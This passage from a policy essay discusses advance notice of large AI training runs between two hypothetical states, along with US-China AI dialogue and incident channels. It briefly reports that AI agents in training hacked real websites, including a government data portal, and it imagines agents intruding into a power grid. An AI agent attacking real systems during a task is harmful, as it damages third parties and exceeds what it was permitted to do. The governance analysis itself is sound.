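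The notices could fairly easily cover later training. The company would send a follow-up report each time it trained the same model with another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Northland would pass on a short notice. It would be harder to cover how the model is used. Northland could announce that a company was about to use a new model to help build its successor, the point at which Amodei would make companies wait. But Southland couldn't tell from outside whether a copy of the model was doing AI research or writing ordinary software.

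Barnett's deeper objection is that once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to other states that it has deleted every copy, so governments have to act before training. He accepts that full monitoring of training matters less to governments satisfied with company reports and lower levels of safety. But he argues that governments need largely the same tools to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. Chip registers and site visits would therefore keep a stricter agreement possible, and they impose a modest burden in the meantime.

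This reply works only if there is time left. Barnett considers the development of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and a notice doesn't prevent that development. Anyone who expects one of the next few runs to produce such a model has good reason to want a power to stop runs.

### Changed plans

Companies often change their plans, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next run from November to January. A 30-day start window allows for small delays. If the start slips into May, Northland sends a corrected notice, but the company doesn't wait again because Southland has already had its two weeks. If the company moves the run to a larger size band before the start, the 14 days begin again, as the wait did for a redesigned warship under the 1936 treaty.

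The company can continue training for longer than planned if Northland reports the change within 48 hours. Stopping 100,000 chips to wait for questions would be expensive, and Southland has no power to refuse the change anyway.

A company could exploit this by always planning runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then extending them past the threshold. The national authority should therefore receive full reports on all runs of at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although Southland would hear only about those above 10²⁶. One late extension may be innocent, but after three in a row the authority would have good reason to treat the company's next planned run as larger than stated.

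### Commercial secrets

The size of a run reveals little about the model's design, though companies may object that rivals could learn too much from it. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with 405 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Southland sees only the size band, so it learns even less about the design, and nothing about the data or methods.

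A rival that got hold of the notice would learn that a new model is coming, and roughly when. It might then rush its own model and take less care. Anthropic published the starting month of its training run anyway, so at least one leading company considers that much disclosure tolerable.

Theft is a more serious concern for companies. Southland's intelligence services would know when to start looking for a valuable new model, and might learn the layout of the building during a visit. Northland can keep inspectors away from screens and storage, because they can count chips without access to either. Protecting the code would be harder if inspectors had to repeat part of the training run, so the agreement leaves that check out until both states have a data centre they trust.

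### Harm during training

A model may do damage before its training ends, because companies train agents to carry out tasks online and an agent might attack a real system while learning. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

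Two weeks' notice wouldn't prevent the damage, but it would help the two governments deal with it. Suppose agents from Northland enter the computers of Southland's electricity grid on 20 April. Southland already has the notice number and the name of a duty officer, so it can ask whether this run is the source. Northland's authority can order a pause. If the intrusion stops when the run does, Southland has some evidence, though not proof, that it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack could also call it off and blame the agents.

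For a notice system to work, the office that receives notices of planned training runs should also handle incidents. The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for handling incidents, but not for receiving notices of planned runs.

### The American-Chinese channel

Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two governments' first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for warnings about AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in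 November.

The published terms don't require either government to announce a planned training run, and they don't define an incident. In October, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the November talks could settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do if a government fails to report. The same questions apply to notices of planned runs, so the two governments could reuse much of the work.

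Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, Global Times reported. Trump named AI as a field for wider cooperation, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*. But in a speech at the same summit, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which gives the speech in Portuguese. Fox News reported him as saying both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His remarks about regulation are consistent if he meant that both leaders wanted national rules, but he may have been speaking to different audiences.

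The day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no specific military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how it would check such a promise (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

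It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. No report of a meeting has come to light, but the officials may have met without publicity.

The expected agenda did not include planned runs either. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before release. Both topics concern models that companies have already trained.

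Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A notice would commit the two governments to much less than a treaty with limits, and Trump might not count it as globalist regulation. But neither Washington nor Beijing currently requires companies to report planned runs, so even with the new channel open, either government could announce a run only if the company had volunteered the information or the government had found out for itself.
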